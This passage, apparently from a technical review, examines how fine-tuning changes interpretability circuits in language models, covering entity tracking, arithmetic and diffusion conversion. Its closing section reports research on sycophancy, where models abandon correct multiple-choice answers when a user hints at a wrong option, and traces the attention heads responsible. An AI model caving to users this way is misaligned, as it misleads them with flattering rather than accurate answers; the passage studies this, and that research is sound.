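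These scores came from EAP-IG. For the same task, circuits found with RelP, a different scoring method, had an overlap of 0.23 with those from EAP-IG. Changing the method thus changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

### Comparing scores instead of sets

One way to avoid an arbitrary cut-off is to keep every edge's score. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls this a soft circuit. The score $c(e)$ is the average change in the model's performance measure when edge $e$ is ablated. Sun divides a task into subtasks, computes a soft circuit $c_s$ for each subtask $s$, and calls the model $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

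$$\inf_{S \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon.$$

$K$ measures the similarity of two soft circuits. Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both circuits rank the edges in the same order. $S$ is one way of dividing the task into subtasks, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of divisions under study. For every division in $\mathcal{P}$, the average similarity between the circuits for two randomly drawn subtasks must exceed $\varepsilon$. Two soft circuits are $\alpha$-equivalent if their similarity is at least $\alpha$.

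For example, suppose four edges score 9, 5, 4 and 1 in one extraction and 9, 4, 5 and 1 in another. The two extractions share only one of their top two edges, so the Jaccard index of those pairs is 1/3, but the rank correlation across all four edges is 0.8. However, rank correlation counts every edge's rank equally, so thousands of unimportant edges can dominate the result in a real model.

Sun applied the definition to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 subtasks for numbers of one to eight digits. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the subtasks formed about five groups. Sums with the longer number first were in a different group from sums with it second, and in some cases swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Unlike in the copying experiment, the variation in circuits accompanied a real difference in behaviour. Sun's circuit stability concerns whether a model treats related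 inputs alike, so a low value doesn't by itself mean the extraction is unreliable.

### Circuits that share and combine parts

Fine-tuning might also build a new ability out of existing circuits. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (*Circuit Compositions*, 2024) studied whether related tasks share parts that can be combined. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing and swapping the first and last items. For each operation, they learned a mask over the individual outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. They trained each mask to reproduce the full model's predictions, with a penalty for every output it kept.

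Most pairs of circuits had an overlap index of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42 and about 60% of the smaller circuit inside the larger. Some of the overlap could be due to chance, because the circuits were large. The largest kept 39% of the outputs, and two random sets of that size would have an index of 0.24.

Circuits that shared parts couldn't always do the same tasks. The copying circuit scored 0.64 for faithfulness on the swapping task, but only 0.01 on the tokens where the two tasks require different answers, because it was still copying.

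Combining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the one for reversing it could perform the "echo" operation, which turns "A B C" into "A B C C", but the two together got 78% of cases right. Other combinations worked less well, such as swapping plus reversing, which reached 33% on shifting. Merging also weakened existing abilities. When Mondorf and colleagues merged the circuits for reversing and swapping, accuracy on reversing fell from 96% to 45%. If fine-tuning joined two old circuits in this way, the result would overlap only partly with either, even though every part of it was old. Containment would reveal this better than the Jaccard index.

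### When a drop in overlap counts

In fine-tuning studies, a drop in circuit overlap is evidence of change only if it exceeds the drop caused by re-extracting the circuit from an unchanged model.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher extracts five verb-agreement circuits from a base model and five from its tuned version, each using a fresh sample of prompts. Pairs of circuits from the same model overlap by 0.50 to 0.63, with a mean of 0.56. Pairs with one circuit from each model have a mean overlap of 0.54. This is only 0.02 below the same-model mean, well within the usual variation, so most of its shortfall from 1 also appears without tuning. For arithmetic circuits, the same-model mean is again 0.56, but the mean between models is 0.31, lower than the overlap of any same-model pair. Only the arithmetic result is evidence that tuning changed the extracted edges.

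The pairs across models should use different prompts, as the pairs within each model do. Otherwise the baseline contains sampling noise that the comparison lacks, and that noise could hide a real change. A low baseline also weakens the test, so the verb-agreement result doesn't prove that nothing changed. The arithmetic result could mean that the model computes sums differently or that the method found another valid subgraph. To find out which, the researcher would have to run the base model's circuit in the tuned model, keeping only the circuit's original edges.

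## Entity tracking in Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions

In 2024, Prakash and colleagues ran a base model's circuit inside its fine-tuned versions. Their results are a main source of the view that fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms a model already has rather than building new ones. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a closely related idea as still "a dominant perspective": that supervised fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities from pretraining. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites other studies that also found existing mechanisms at work after further training. The 2024 study covers one task, one base model and three fine-tuned versions.

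### The box task

A typical prompt lists what is in each box, starting with "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". The right answer is "apple". Each prompt has seven objects and seven boxes labeled with random letters, so picking one of the objects at random gives an accuracy of 0.14. The list names each object before its box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't find an earlier copy of the question's wording and continue it. Objects never move between boxes, so the task is closer to lookup than to tracking changes.

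Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, got 66% of the prompts right. Vicuna, a version trained on conversations shared by chatbot users, got 67%. Goat and FLoat, both trained on synthetic arithmetic problems, got 82%. Goat was trained with LoRA, while FLoat's training changed all the weights.

It is odd that arithmetic training helps a model remember what is in a box, and the effect may not be general. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared base models with further-trained versions in several model families. Extra training on code clearly helped, but training on mathematics had no consistent benefit.

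### Tracing the circuit with path patching

To find the circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, a method that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. Path patching measures how much one head, the sender, matters through its direct effect on one receiver, such as the query of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a noise prompt with other objects, letters and question, and save every head's output from both runs.
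2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the noise prompt and holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record the query that the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwriting only that query, and let everything after it respond normally.

The score is the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

$$\frac{p_{patch} - p_{orig}}{p_{orig}}.$$

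If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the score is −0.25. The paths with the most negative scores go into the circuit. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They warn that a result for one dataset often doesn't hold for another.

Prakash and colleagues used 300 prompts and worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the answer, then for heads that affect those, and so on. This gave four groups, which pass information along in the following order:

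- Five Structure Readers work at the first mention of the box in question, the "F" in "The apple is in Box F". They gather information about that part of the list.
- Twenty Position Detectors work at the "F" in the question and take up this information through their values.
- Seven Position Transmitters carry it to the last token, also through their values.
- Forty Value Fetchers, also at the last token, receive it in their queries. It directs their attention to "apple", which they copy to the output.

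Each node in this circuit is a head at one token position. A few heads appear in more than one group, so the 72 nodes correspond to 67 of the model's 1,024 heads.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep, so the researchers chose 90 and then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy when some similar heads were missing. They tested the remaining 72 by setting all other heads to their average output and leaving every MLP running. The circuit matched the full model's accuracy of 0.66, while random circuits of the same size scored about zero.

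### The old circuit and two new ones

Prakash and colleagues ran the 72 heads unaltered in the tuned models, where the heads' faithfulness was 0.97 (Vicuna), 0.89 (Goat) and 0.88 (FLoat). They also extracted new circuits from Goat and FLoat and tested those in all four models. The table shows accuracy on the box task.

| Heads left working | Llama | Vicuna | Goat | FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
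| Llama's circuit (72) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Goat's circuit (175) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FLoat's circuit (175) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit alone is more accurate than the whole base model was. The mechanism therefore survived, and the same heads now produce more correct answers. But they account for less than half of the improvement. In Goat, the circuit's accuracy rose by 0.07 and the full model's by 0.16.

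The new searches found a 175-head circuit in both Goat and FLoat. Prakash and colleagues describe each as roughly containing the old circuit, and conclude that fine-tuning added components to it. In their lists, 54 of the 72 old heads reappear in the same group in each model, which gives a containment of 0.75 but a Jaccard index of only 0.28. Of the 18 that don't reappear in their old group in Goat, five were Value Fetchers in Llama and are Position Transmitters in Goat, at the same token. They may have taken on a different role, or they may have had borderline scores for both groups.

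It is less certain that fine-tuning made the circuit bigger. The researchers chose to start with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for each of the other two models, and pruning removed only a modest share each time. If they had started with 200 heads in Llama, they might also have ended with far more than 72.

Goat's circuit also reaches 0.77 in the untuned Llama, 0.11 more than Llama's own 72-head circuit. Prakash and colleagues suggest that Goat's circuit beats the full model because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. But Llama's circuit leaves out nearly all of those heads too, so most of the difference between the two circuits must come from Goat's extra heads. Many of these extra heads could apparently already help before any arithmetic training. By contrast, FLoat's circuit beats Llama's by only 0.03 in Llama but by 0.10 in FLoat, which suggests that FLoat's extra heads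 became useful mainly through training.

The study did not run a second search in Llama on fresh prompts as a baseline, so we can't tell how many of the 18 heads would have dropped out even without fine-tuning.

### What the heads carry

The same heads could still be doing different work after fine-tuning. To check this, Prakash and colleagues used component masking (DCM), which comes from Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*. The researcher specifies what the output should become when activations from a second prompt replace those from the first. The method then learns which parts of the model to patch to get that result. Each part $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

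$$w_i\, v_i + (1 - w_i)\, v'_i,$$

where $v_i$ is its output on the first prompt and $v'_i$ its output on the second. Training adjusts the weights to produce the specified answer and penalises patching many parts. At the end, the weights are rounded to 0 or 1. Unlike patching heads one at a time, this can find heads that only have an effect together.

The components this method selects depend on the requirements the researcher sets. Davies and colleagues looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable in a sum. When they required only that the answer follow the second prompt's value, the method mostly selected late MLPs, which probably write the finished answer. They then also required the answer to stay the same when the second prompt differed only in having a minus sign instead of a plus. The method then selected nine attention heads and one MLP, and success on the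 second requirement rose from 11% to 82%.

In the box task, the patched heads could carry the object, its position in the list or the letter of its box. Suppose the first prompt lists a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, followed by a question about Box X. The second lists a book, a cup and a computer in boxes A, B and C, followed by a question about Box C. After patching from the second prompt into the first, the model should answer "computer" if the heads carry the object. If they carry its position, the answer should be "cross", the third object in the first list. To test for the letter, the second prompt's question is about Box Y instead, and the answer should become "pot" if the heads carry the letter.

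All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and five of the seven Position Transmitters carried its position. The Structure Readers showed none of the three effects, so only their attention pattern supports their name. When the researchers patched the same heads in the fine-tuned models, they found the same roles, and the Value Fetchers were better at delivering the right object. The groups in the two 175-head circuits also had these roles. These results are evidence that fine-tuning preserved the algorithm as well as the components.

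However, position seems to be only part of the algorithm. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine newer instruction-tuned models with lists of up to twenty items. Position largely determined the answer near either end of the list but explained only about 20% of the models' behaviour in the middle. There the models relied more on two other mechanisms, one that uses the word in the question to find its partner and one that points directly to the answer. The paper also notes that position alone predicted behaviour poorly in the seven-box study. Fine-tuning could therefore have changed other parts of the algorithm without these tests detecting it.

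### Moving activations from one model to another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP), which uses two models and one prompt rather than the one model and two prompts of ordinary activation patching. They ran Llama on a box prompt and replaced the outputs of one group of heads with those of the same heads in Goat or FLoat.

Replacing the Value Fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the tuned models. Replacing the Position Transmitters' outputs also improved accuracy substantially, but by less. The researchers conclude that the tuned models transmit better positional information and fetch a better representation of the object.

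This works only if Llama's later layers can use activations from a model with different weights. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, call the earlier circuit evidence narrow, but they found similar compatibility in thirteen pairs of models. The tuned versions tended to behave like their predecessors when given the predecessors' activations.

CMAP is less informative about where the improvement came from. The Value Fetchers are the last step in the circuit, so copying their outputs from Goat into Llama also copies the effects of any improvements in Goat's earlier heads and MLPs. The gain from the Position Transmitters suggests that some of the improvement arises before the Value Fetchers. To test the Value Fetchers themselves, one could give Llama Goat's weights for those heads without changing their inputs.

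### Wrappers around intact abilities

Prakash and colleagues studied an ability that improved, but fine-tuning can also make an ability seem to disappear. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied such cases in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They built some of their models with Tracr, which compiles a program into transformer weights, so they knew exactly how those models originally worked.

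Jain and colleagues took a compiled model that counted how often the letter "a" occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer on those examples by counting "a" as before and adding a constant. They call this kind of small addition a wrapper, because the old ability still works underneath it. They ran the same experiment on a transformer with three million parameters that had learned to count from strings generated by an artificial grammar.

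If fine-tuning has only added a wrapper, removing the wrapper should bring the old ability back. In the model that had learned to count, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the accuracy on "a" and reduced the accuracy on "b". The researchers chose these neurons by measuring their effect on examples of the old task, but deleting so few neurons is very unlikely to create an ability to count.

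They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers used to read a quantity from a model's activations. In most settings, the number of "a"s was still readable from the middle layers after fine-tuning. By itself, that doesn't show that the model still uses the number.

The third test was to retrain the models on the old task. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had seen plenty of "b" counting in pretraining recovered the ability to count "a" within 100 to 1,000 steps of retraining. Models that had rarely seen it needed about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining, but not "a", needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). The first group therefore learned much faster than the control, and the second group only modestly faster.

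Jain and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They fine-tuned it in several ways to stop producing plot twists, and compared it with a control whose pretraining data had no twists. One method left the model writing twists in 12% of stories, the same as the control, so it gives the most direct comparison. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, this model wrote them in 44% or 56% of stories, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the shares were 81% or 69% for the fine-tuned model and 44% for the control. The fine-tuned model relearned twists faster than the control learned them, so it had kept something useful for writing them.

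The wrapper result depends on fine-tuning with a low learning rate. The grammar experiments used a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate, which is common in practice. On the compiled model, fine-tuning at the highest rate tested damaged the counting mechanism, and retraining at a very low rate didn't restore it. The clearest wrappers also appeared when the data let the model use the old ability as a shortcut. Neither condition has to hold when a company trains a large model for a new purpose.

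### How far the inference reaches

Llama-7B could already do the box task well above chance before fine-tuning, so this case can't show what fine-tuning does when the model has no working mechanism to strengthen. Fine-tuning on arithmetic that the base model cannot do is a harder test, and it changes the circuit's edges considerably. Whether a model keeps particular facts has to be tested separately from whether it keeps an ability.

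The circuit includes only attention heads. Every MLP stayed on in every test, so if fine-tuning improved the MLPs, the gain would count as an improvement in the circuit. The tests also left all connections between the circuit's 72 heads in place, as the source-level test in the Pythia experiments did, so they would not detect rewiring among those heads.

Nor does a circuit that still works have to be the only one in use. The researchers' own checks suggest that the tuned models had alternatives. They removed each model's Value Fetchers while leaving the rest of the model running, and then did the same with only the circuit running:

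| Value Fetchers removed | Accuracy left, full model | Accuracy left, circuit only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (40) | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Goat (68) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| FLoat (68) | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Without its Value Fetchers, Llama did little better than guessing. FLoat lost more heads and still got half of the prompts right, so heads outside its circuit must be able to fetch the object. They may do so all the time, or only when the main heads are removed. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the name, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. If the fine-tuned models have more of these alternative heads than Llama, fine-tuning changed the mechanism in a way the faithfulness scores don't show.

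The circuit may also be specific to Llama. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three other models on a similar task, matching people to cities. It found that heads attending to the previous token mattered most in OLMo and OLMoE but not in Pythia, although Pythia named the right city only 49% of the time. Prakash and colleagues say that testing whether their result is typical will require more tasks and models. Their models date from 2023, and much of the evidence in the following sections comes from newer ones.

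## Fine-tuning on arithmetic the base model cannot do

Llama-7B could answer two thirds of the box prompts before any fine-tuning, and nobody trained its fine-tuned versions on boxes. In their 2025 study of arithmetic, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier research found that fine-tuning strengthens existing circuits because it chose cases like this. Either the base model already did the task well, as GPT-2 does with the John-and-Mary prompts (about 98% correct), or the fine-tuning used general data. People often fine-tune a model because it does something badly, so Wang and colleagues chose mathematical tasks on which the base model is weak. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mainly by changing the connections between parts.

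### Following a circuit through training

In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B separately on five tasks: adding and subtracting, multiplying and dividing, continuing number sequences, finding least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions such as y = 5x + 201. They trained it with LoRA on 80% of the examples and used the rest to measure accuracy and extract circuits. Before fine-tuning, the model already got 47% of additions and subtractions right with numbers up to 100, 10% with numbers up to 500, and between 16% and 40% on the other four tasks.

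They extracted a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints along the way, each time keeping the 5% of edges that EAP-IG scored highest. They defined the rate of change as

$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n}{n\,N},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of edges (or nodes) that changed in the $i$-th step from one checkpoint to the next, $n$ is the number of steps, and $N$ is the number of edges (or nodes) in the initial circuit. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and edges came and went mostly in the middle layers. The early layers hardly changed.

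The changes also became fewer as training went on. Wang and colleagues describe this as the circuit converging, though weights usually move less as the error falls. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, which the researchers tested only on addition and subtraction.

### A faithful circuit for wrong answers

The circuits reproduced over 70% of the full model's performance at every stage, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the early circuits are as valid as the late ones. But this measure, called faithfulness, only shows how well a circuit matches its own model. If the base model answers "61 − 45 =" with 26, a circuit that also answers 26 is perfectly faithful. That circuit may do no subtraction and only recognise that a two-digit number should come next. Most of its edges could then differ from those of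 the tuned circuit even if fine-tuning rewired no arithmetic mechanism. Extracting the base circuit only from problems the base model solves would avoid this. The base model solves nearly half of the problems with numbers up to 100.

### Why edges would change more than nodes anyway

A node stays in a circuit as long as one of its edges does. Pythia-1.4B has about 410 nodes and about 230,000 edges, counted the same way as GPT-2 small's 32,491. A 5% circuit therefore has around 11,600 edges, an average of 28 leaving each node, and half of them could be replaced without a well-connected node dropping out. Edges would show more turnover than nodes even if they changed at random, so the two- to threefold difference in turnover is weak evidence that fine-tuning acts on edges rather than nodes.

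The formula also adds up changes between successive checkpoints instead of comparing the first circuit with the last, so an edge near the cut-off that drops out of the circuit and later returns counts as two changes, even though the final circuit is the same.

Keeping 5% of edges throughout may inflate the turnover further. In *Circuit Condensation*, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits that the same search found. If arithmetic training does this too, the tuned circuit contains more edges that the task doesn't need, and which of these edges it includes depends on small differences in score.

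Wang and colleagues ran a test that could have supplied a baseline. They altered 10% to 90% of the prompts, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, extracted the circuit again, and computed its edge overlap with the original. The base and tuned models both gave much more repeatable circuits than a model with random weights, so EAP-IG was detecting real structure in the base model despite its low accuracy. But comparing them with a random model can't show whether fine-tuning changed the circuit more than re-extraction does.

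Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, came closer to a fair comparison, using the same extraction method and the same 5% cut-off. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. Edge overlap between the base and instruction-tuned versions was 0.47 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The circuits for low and high irrelevant numbers within a single model overlapped only slightly more, by 0.49 to 0.55. A difference of this size, about a third of the edges, can therefore arise without any fine-tuning.

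However, the edges didn't always work equally well in both versions. With low numbers, the base Qwen model's own edges had a faithfulness of 0.92, while the edges chosen in the tuned version reached only 0.29 in the base model. Measuring overlap alone would not have shown this difference. Wang and colleagues did not run this kind of transfer test on arithmetic.

### Adding capacity where edges change

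If edge changes show where learning happens, adding trainable weights there should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with CircuitLoRA, which compares the circuits before and after fine-tuning, finds the five layers with the most edge change, and trains the base model again with larger LoRA matrices in those layers. It outperformed ordinary LoRA with a similar number of trainable weights by an average of 2.46%. The table shows accuracy in percent for one of the two sizes they tried, including a control with larger matrices in five random layers.

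| Task | Base model | Ordinary LoRA | Random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums up to 300 | 18.3 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Sequences | 15.7 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| Linear functions | 32.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

The random control shows that uneven capacity doesn't help by itself. But about half of the gain in this table comes from sequences, where the selected layers also trained at twice the learning rate of ordinary LoRA. If the random layers didn't get the same rate, the higher rate could explain some of the difference. The method also requires fine-tuning the model once to find out which layers to enlarge. A simpler control would choose the layers whose weights moved the most, without using circuits.

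Wang and colleagues also included a task that the base model couldn't do. It scored 0.9% on two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) * 45". The researchers merged the circuits for the two single operations and compared the result with the circuit for the two-step task. These circuits shared 69 of their 100 strongest edges, compared with 51 for the two single operations. Most of the two-step circuit's strongest edges therefore also belonged to circuits for simpler arithmetic.

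### Whether starting accuracy makes the difference

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, compared tasks of different starting accuracy in one model, Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned all its weights on each task while also training it to keep its answers to a set of science questions. Their measure of change, circuit distance, adds up the absolute change in every edge's causal effect, so it needs no cut-off. They also measured repeatability, the rank correlation between circuits from different samples of the same data. Each row covers three tasks:

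| Accuracy before fine-tuning | Distance, attention (×10⁻⁵) | Distance, MLPs (×10⁻⁵) | Repeatability, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 1.35–1.89 | 0.67–1.11 | 0.45–0.53 |
| Above 70% | 0.89–1.12 | 0.59–0.95 | 0.68–0.85 |
| 100% (only prompts already solved) | 0.80–1.06 | 0.74–0.89 | 0.80–0.85 |

Attention changed more on the tasks where the model started weak, as Wang and colleagues would expect. But on prompts that the model already answered perfectly, attention changed about 60% as much. Some of this change may be noise, because absolute differences can't cancel out. Noise probably also explains part of the gap between strong and weak tasks, since circuits for the weak tasks were less repeatable.

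The same group tested whether a base model's circuit helps in choosing which weights to train. On arithmetic, training only the 800 weight matrices that mattered most in the base model worked no better than training 800 random ones. Choosing the matrices from the circuit found after fine-tuning worked better. This is consistent with the CircuitLoRA result, which also depends on the circuit found after fine-tuning.

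### Converting a model to diffusion

Arithmetic fine-tuning still trains a model to predict the next token. Kong and colleagues studied two models whose further training taught them instead to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Dream was made from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives the overlap between the 1,000 strongest edges before and after conversion, and the average layer of the circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, weighted by importance.

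| Task | Overlap, Qwen pair | Overlap, LLaMA pair | Average layer, Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.193 | 0.088 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Naming a later year | 0.290 | 0.054 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Filling a gap in a sentence | 0.225 | 0.018 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 0.032 | 16.5 → 4.8 |

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 6 and 8. An overlap of 0.008 means about 16 of the 1,000 edges were the same, compared with about 320 for John and Mary. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps old pathways where the preceding text is enough to find the answer, and reorganises them where the answer depends on the whole sequence.

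The shift in depth supports this better than the overlaps do, since in the Qwen pair gap-filling has a higher overlap than John and Mary. However, the size of the shift for gap-filling is uncertain, because the average layer was 3.8 with three filling-in steps but about 10.6 with two or four.

The circuits cover only problems that both models solved, about 20% of the total for Countdown. Wrong answers therefore don't complicate the comparison as they did in the arithmetic study, so the near-complete turnover in the circuits is stronger evidence that the mechanism changed. The circuits don't show how the converted model solves the problems that only it can solve.

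Two circuits can overlap little and still share the most important edges. On the John-and-Mary task, removing the edges that both Qwen circuits shared cut accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92%. The overlap also depends on the prompts, and rose from 0.193 to 0.390 for the same two models with a different kind of corrupted prompt.

### Predicting the circuit before fine-tuning

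If fine-tuning changes circuits in a regular way, it should be possible to estimate the later circuit in advance. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried this with Mistral-7B. They first fine-tuned it very lightly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, to get a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$. They then extrapolated this change to estimate how much each part would matter after full training:

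$$E_{tuned}(a) \approx E_{base}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

$E(a)$ is the attribution score of part $a$, and $S$ is the rate at which that score changes with the weights $\theta$. $K$ sets how far to extrapolate. The formula averages $S$ at the two ends of the path, as one might estimate a distance from the starting and final speeds. The researchers averaged the results over ten values of $K$.

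Across four tasks, the base model's 50 most important parts included 9 to 13 of the top 50 in the fully fine-tuned model, while the predicted list included 14 to 18. The method therefore improves on the base circuit but misses most of the fine-tuned one. It isn't clear how much better a prediction could do, because the comparison doesn't include how many of the 50 would recur after fine-tuning again with a different random seed.

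These parts are weight matrices or neurons rather than edges, so the finding that nodes stay largely the same doesn't show that a short list of the most important parts would also stay the same. A circuit with thousands of edges can retain nearly all of a network's parts even if their ranking by importance changes completely.

The researchers chose the range of $K$ by comparing their predictions with the tuned model, so the method did not rely on the base model alone. Values from 10 to 80 worked for tasks with a starting accuracy near zero, and values up to 10 worked for tasks the model could already do fairly well. This is further evidence that tasks the base model does poorly require larger changes.

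Assigning LoRA capacity by the predicted circuit gave 100% on multiple-choice arithmetic, compared with 83.5% for the base circuit and 76.4% for a random assignment. Using scores taken straight after the light fine-tuning, without extrapolation, gave 99.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the extrapolation. The extrapolation mattered more on problems with more digits or steps.

### What could explain the disagreement

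The results of the box study and the arithmetic study could both be true of the same model, because Prakash and colleagues mainly tested whether the old circuit still works in the tuned model, while Wang and colleagues tested whether a new search finds the same edges. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search, they also found a lot of turnover, with an overlap of only 0.28 between the heads in Llama's circuit and Goat's.

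The training also differed. Pythia was trained on the task that the researchers then analysed, and it started from a lower accuracy, while nothing in Goat's or FLoat's training directly rewarded a new way of tracking boxes. *Navigating by Old Maps* suggests that starting accuracy matters, but it can't show how much.

Pythia's addition tasks would allow a more decisive experiment, because starting accuracy falls from 47% to 10% as the numbers get larger while the operations stay the same. For each range of numbers, researchers would extract several circuits before and after fine-tuning. Each extraction would use fresh prompts that the model solves and keep the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed faithfulness. They would then run the base model's circuits in the tuned model with only the original edges active. If these circuits recover most of the tuned model's accuracy for small numbers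 but not for large ones, starting ability explains the disagreement. If they work for every range, even where a new search finds other edges, the disagreement comes from the measures. If they fail for every range, training on the task itself may rewire the circuit, and repeating the test on a Pythia model tuned on unrelated data would check that.

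## What supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning each change

The arithmetic models were fine-tuned once, but chat assistants usually go through several rounds, and comparing only the base and finished models can't show which round caused a change. Gupta and colleagues therefore followed one circuit through the public checkpoints of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, two sets of open models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They conclude that the circuit already exists after pretraining, and that later training changes when and how strongly the model uses it.

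### Heads that follow a hint

The behaviour is a form of sycophancy. The model gets a multiple-choice question with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". It caves if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the wrong option when the cue is present. Gupta and colleagues used three other kinds of cue: a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example that pairs the same question with a wrong label.

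To find the heads involved, they patched one head at a time at the last token, replacing its output with the one from the prompt without the cue, and counted how often this restored the right answer. They call a head a reader if it attends most strongly to the letter of the suggested option. Patching a writer head restores many right answers, but the head usually attends to other tokens. The reader label is only descriptive, since a head may attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it.

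The researchers then patched the eight most effective heads together, almost entirely on cases they hadn't used to select those heads. This reversed 92% of the switched answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, eight heads reversed only 44% and sixteen reversed 58%, so more of the network is involved in that model.

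These figures pool the four kinds of cue, which seem to depend on overlapping sets of heads in Llama and Gemma-2-9B. In those two models, heads chosen with three kinds of cue reversed 60% to 98% of the switches caused by the fourth. The heads are also redundant, much like the six neurons for "an". In four of five models, ablating the best single head reduced caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head.

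The circuit has much less effect outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the switched answers in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the most effective random set. These results don't support treating the heads as the model's general mechanism for sycophancy.

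### Whether tuning built the heads

Whether a tuned model caves to a cue more often than its base model depends on the format of the prompt. In chat format, where special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, the Llama-3.1-8B base model caved on none of 40 prompts and Meta's tuned version on 48%. In plain text, on 173 prompts, the base model caved on 75% and the tuned version on 58%. The chat comparison is misleading because the base model rarely answers correctly in that format, which leaves few answers for a cue to change. Across six models in plain text, tuning significantly reduced caving in four and increased it in one, OLMo-2-7B. That increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored generated answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

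Restoring the base model's weights in six heads did not reduce cue-following, which suggests that tuning had not built the behavior into those weights. Gupta and colleagues took three readers and three writers in the SFT version of Tulu-3-8B and replaced their query weights and output weights (which determine what a head writes to the residual stream) with the base model's. On a fixed set of prompts, the tuned model picked the suggested option 80% of the time before the replacement and 81% to 82% afterwards. The prompts and scoring could detect a change, since copying the SFT model's first twelve layers into the base model raised the share from 21% to 90%.

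The box study did not include a test like this. Copying weights, unlike copying activations, does not change the heads' inputs, so the result means the difference in caving lies outside those weights. The heads may still receive quite different information after tuning.

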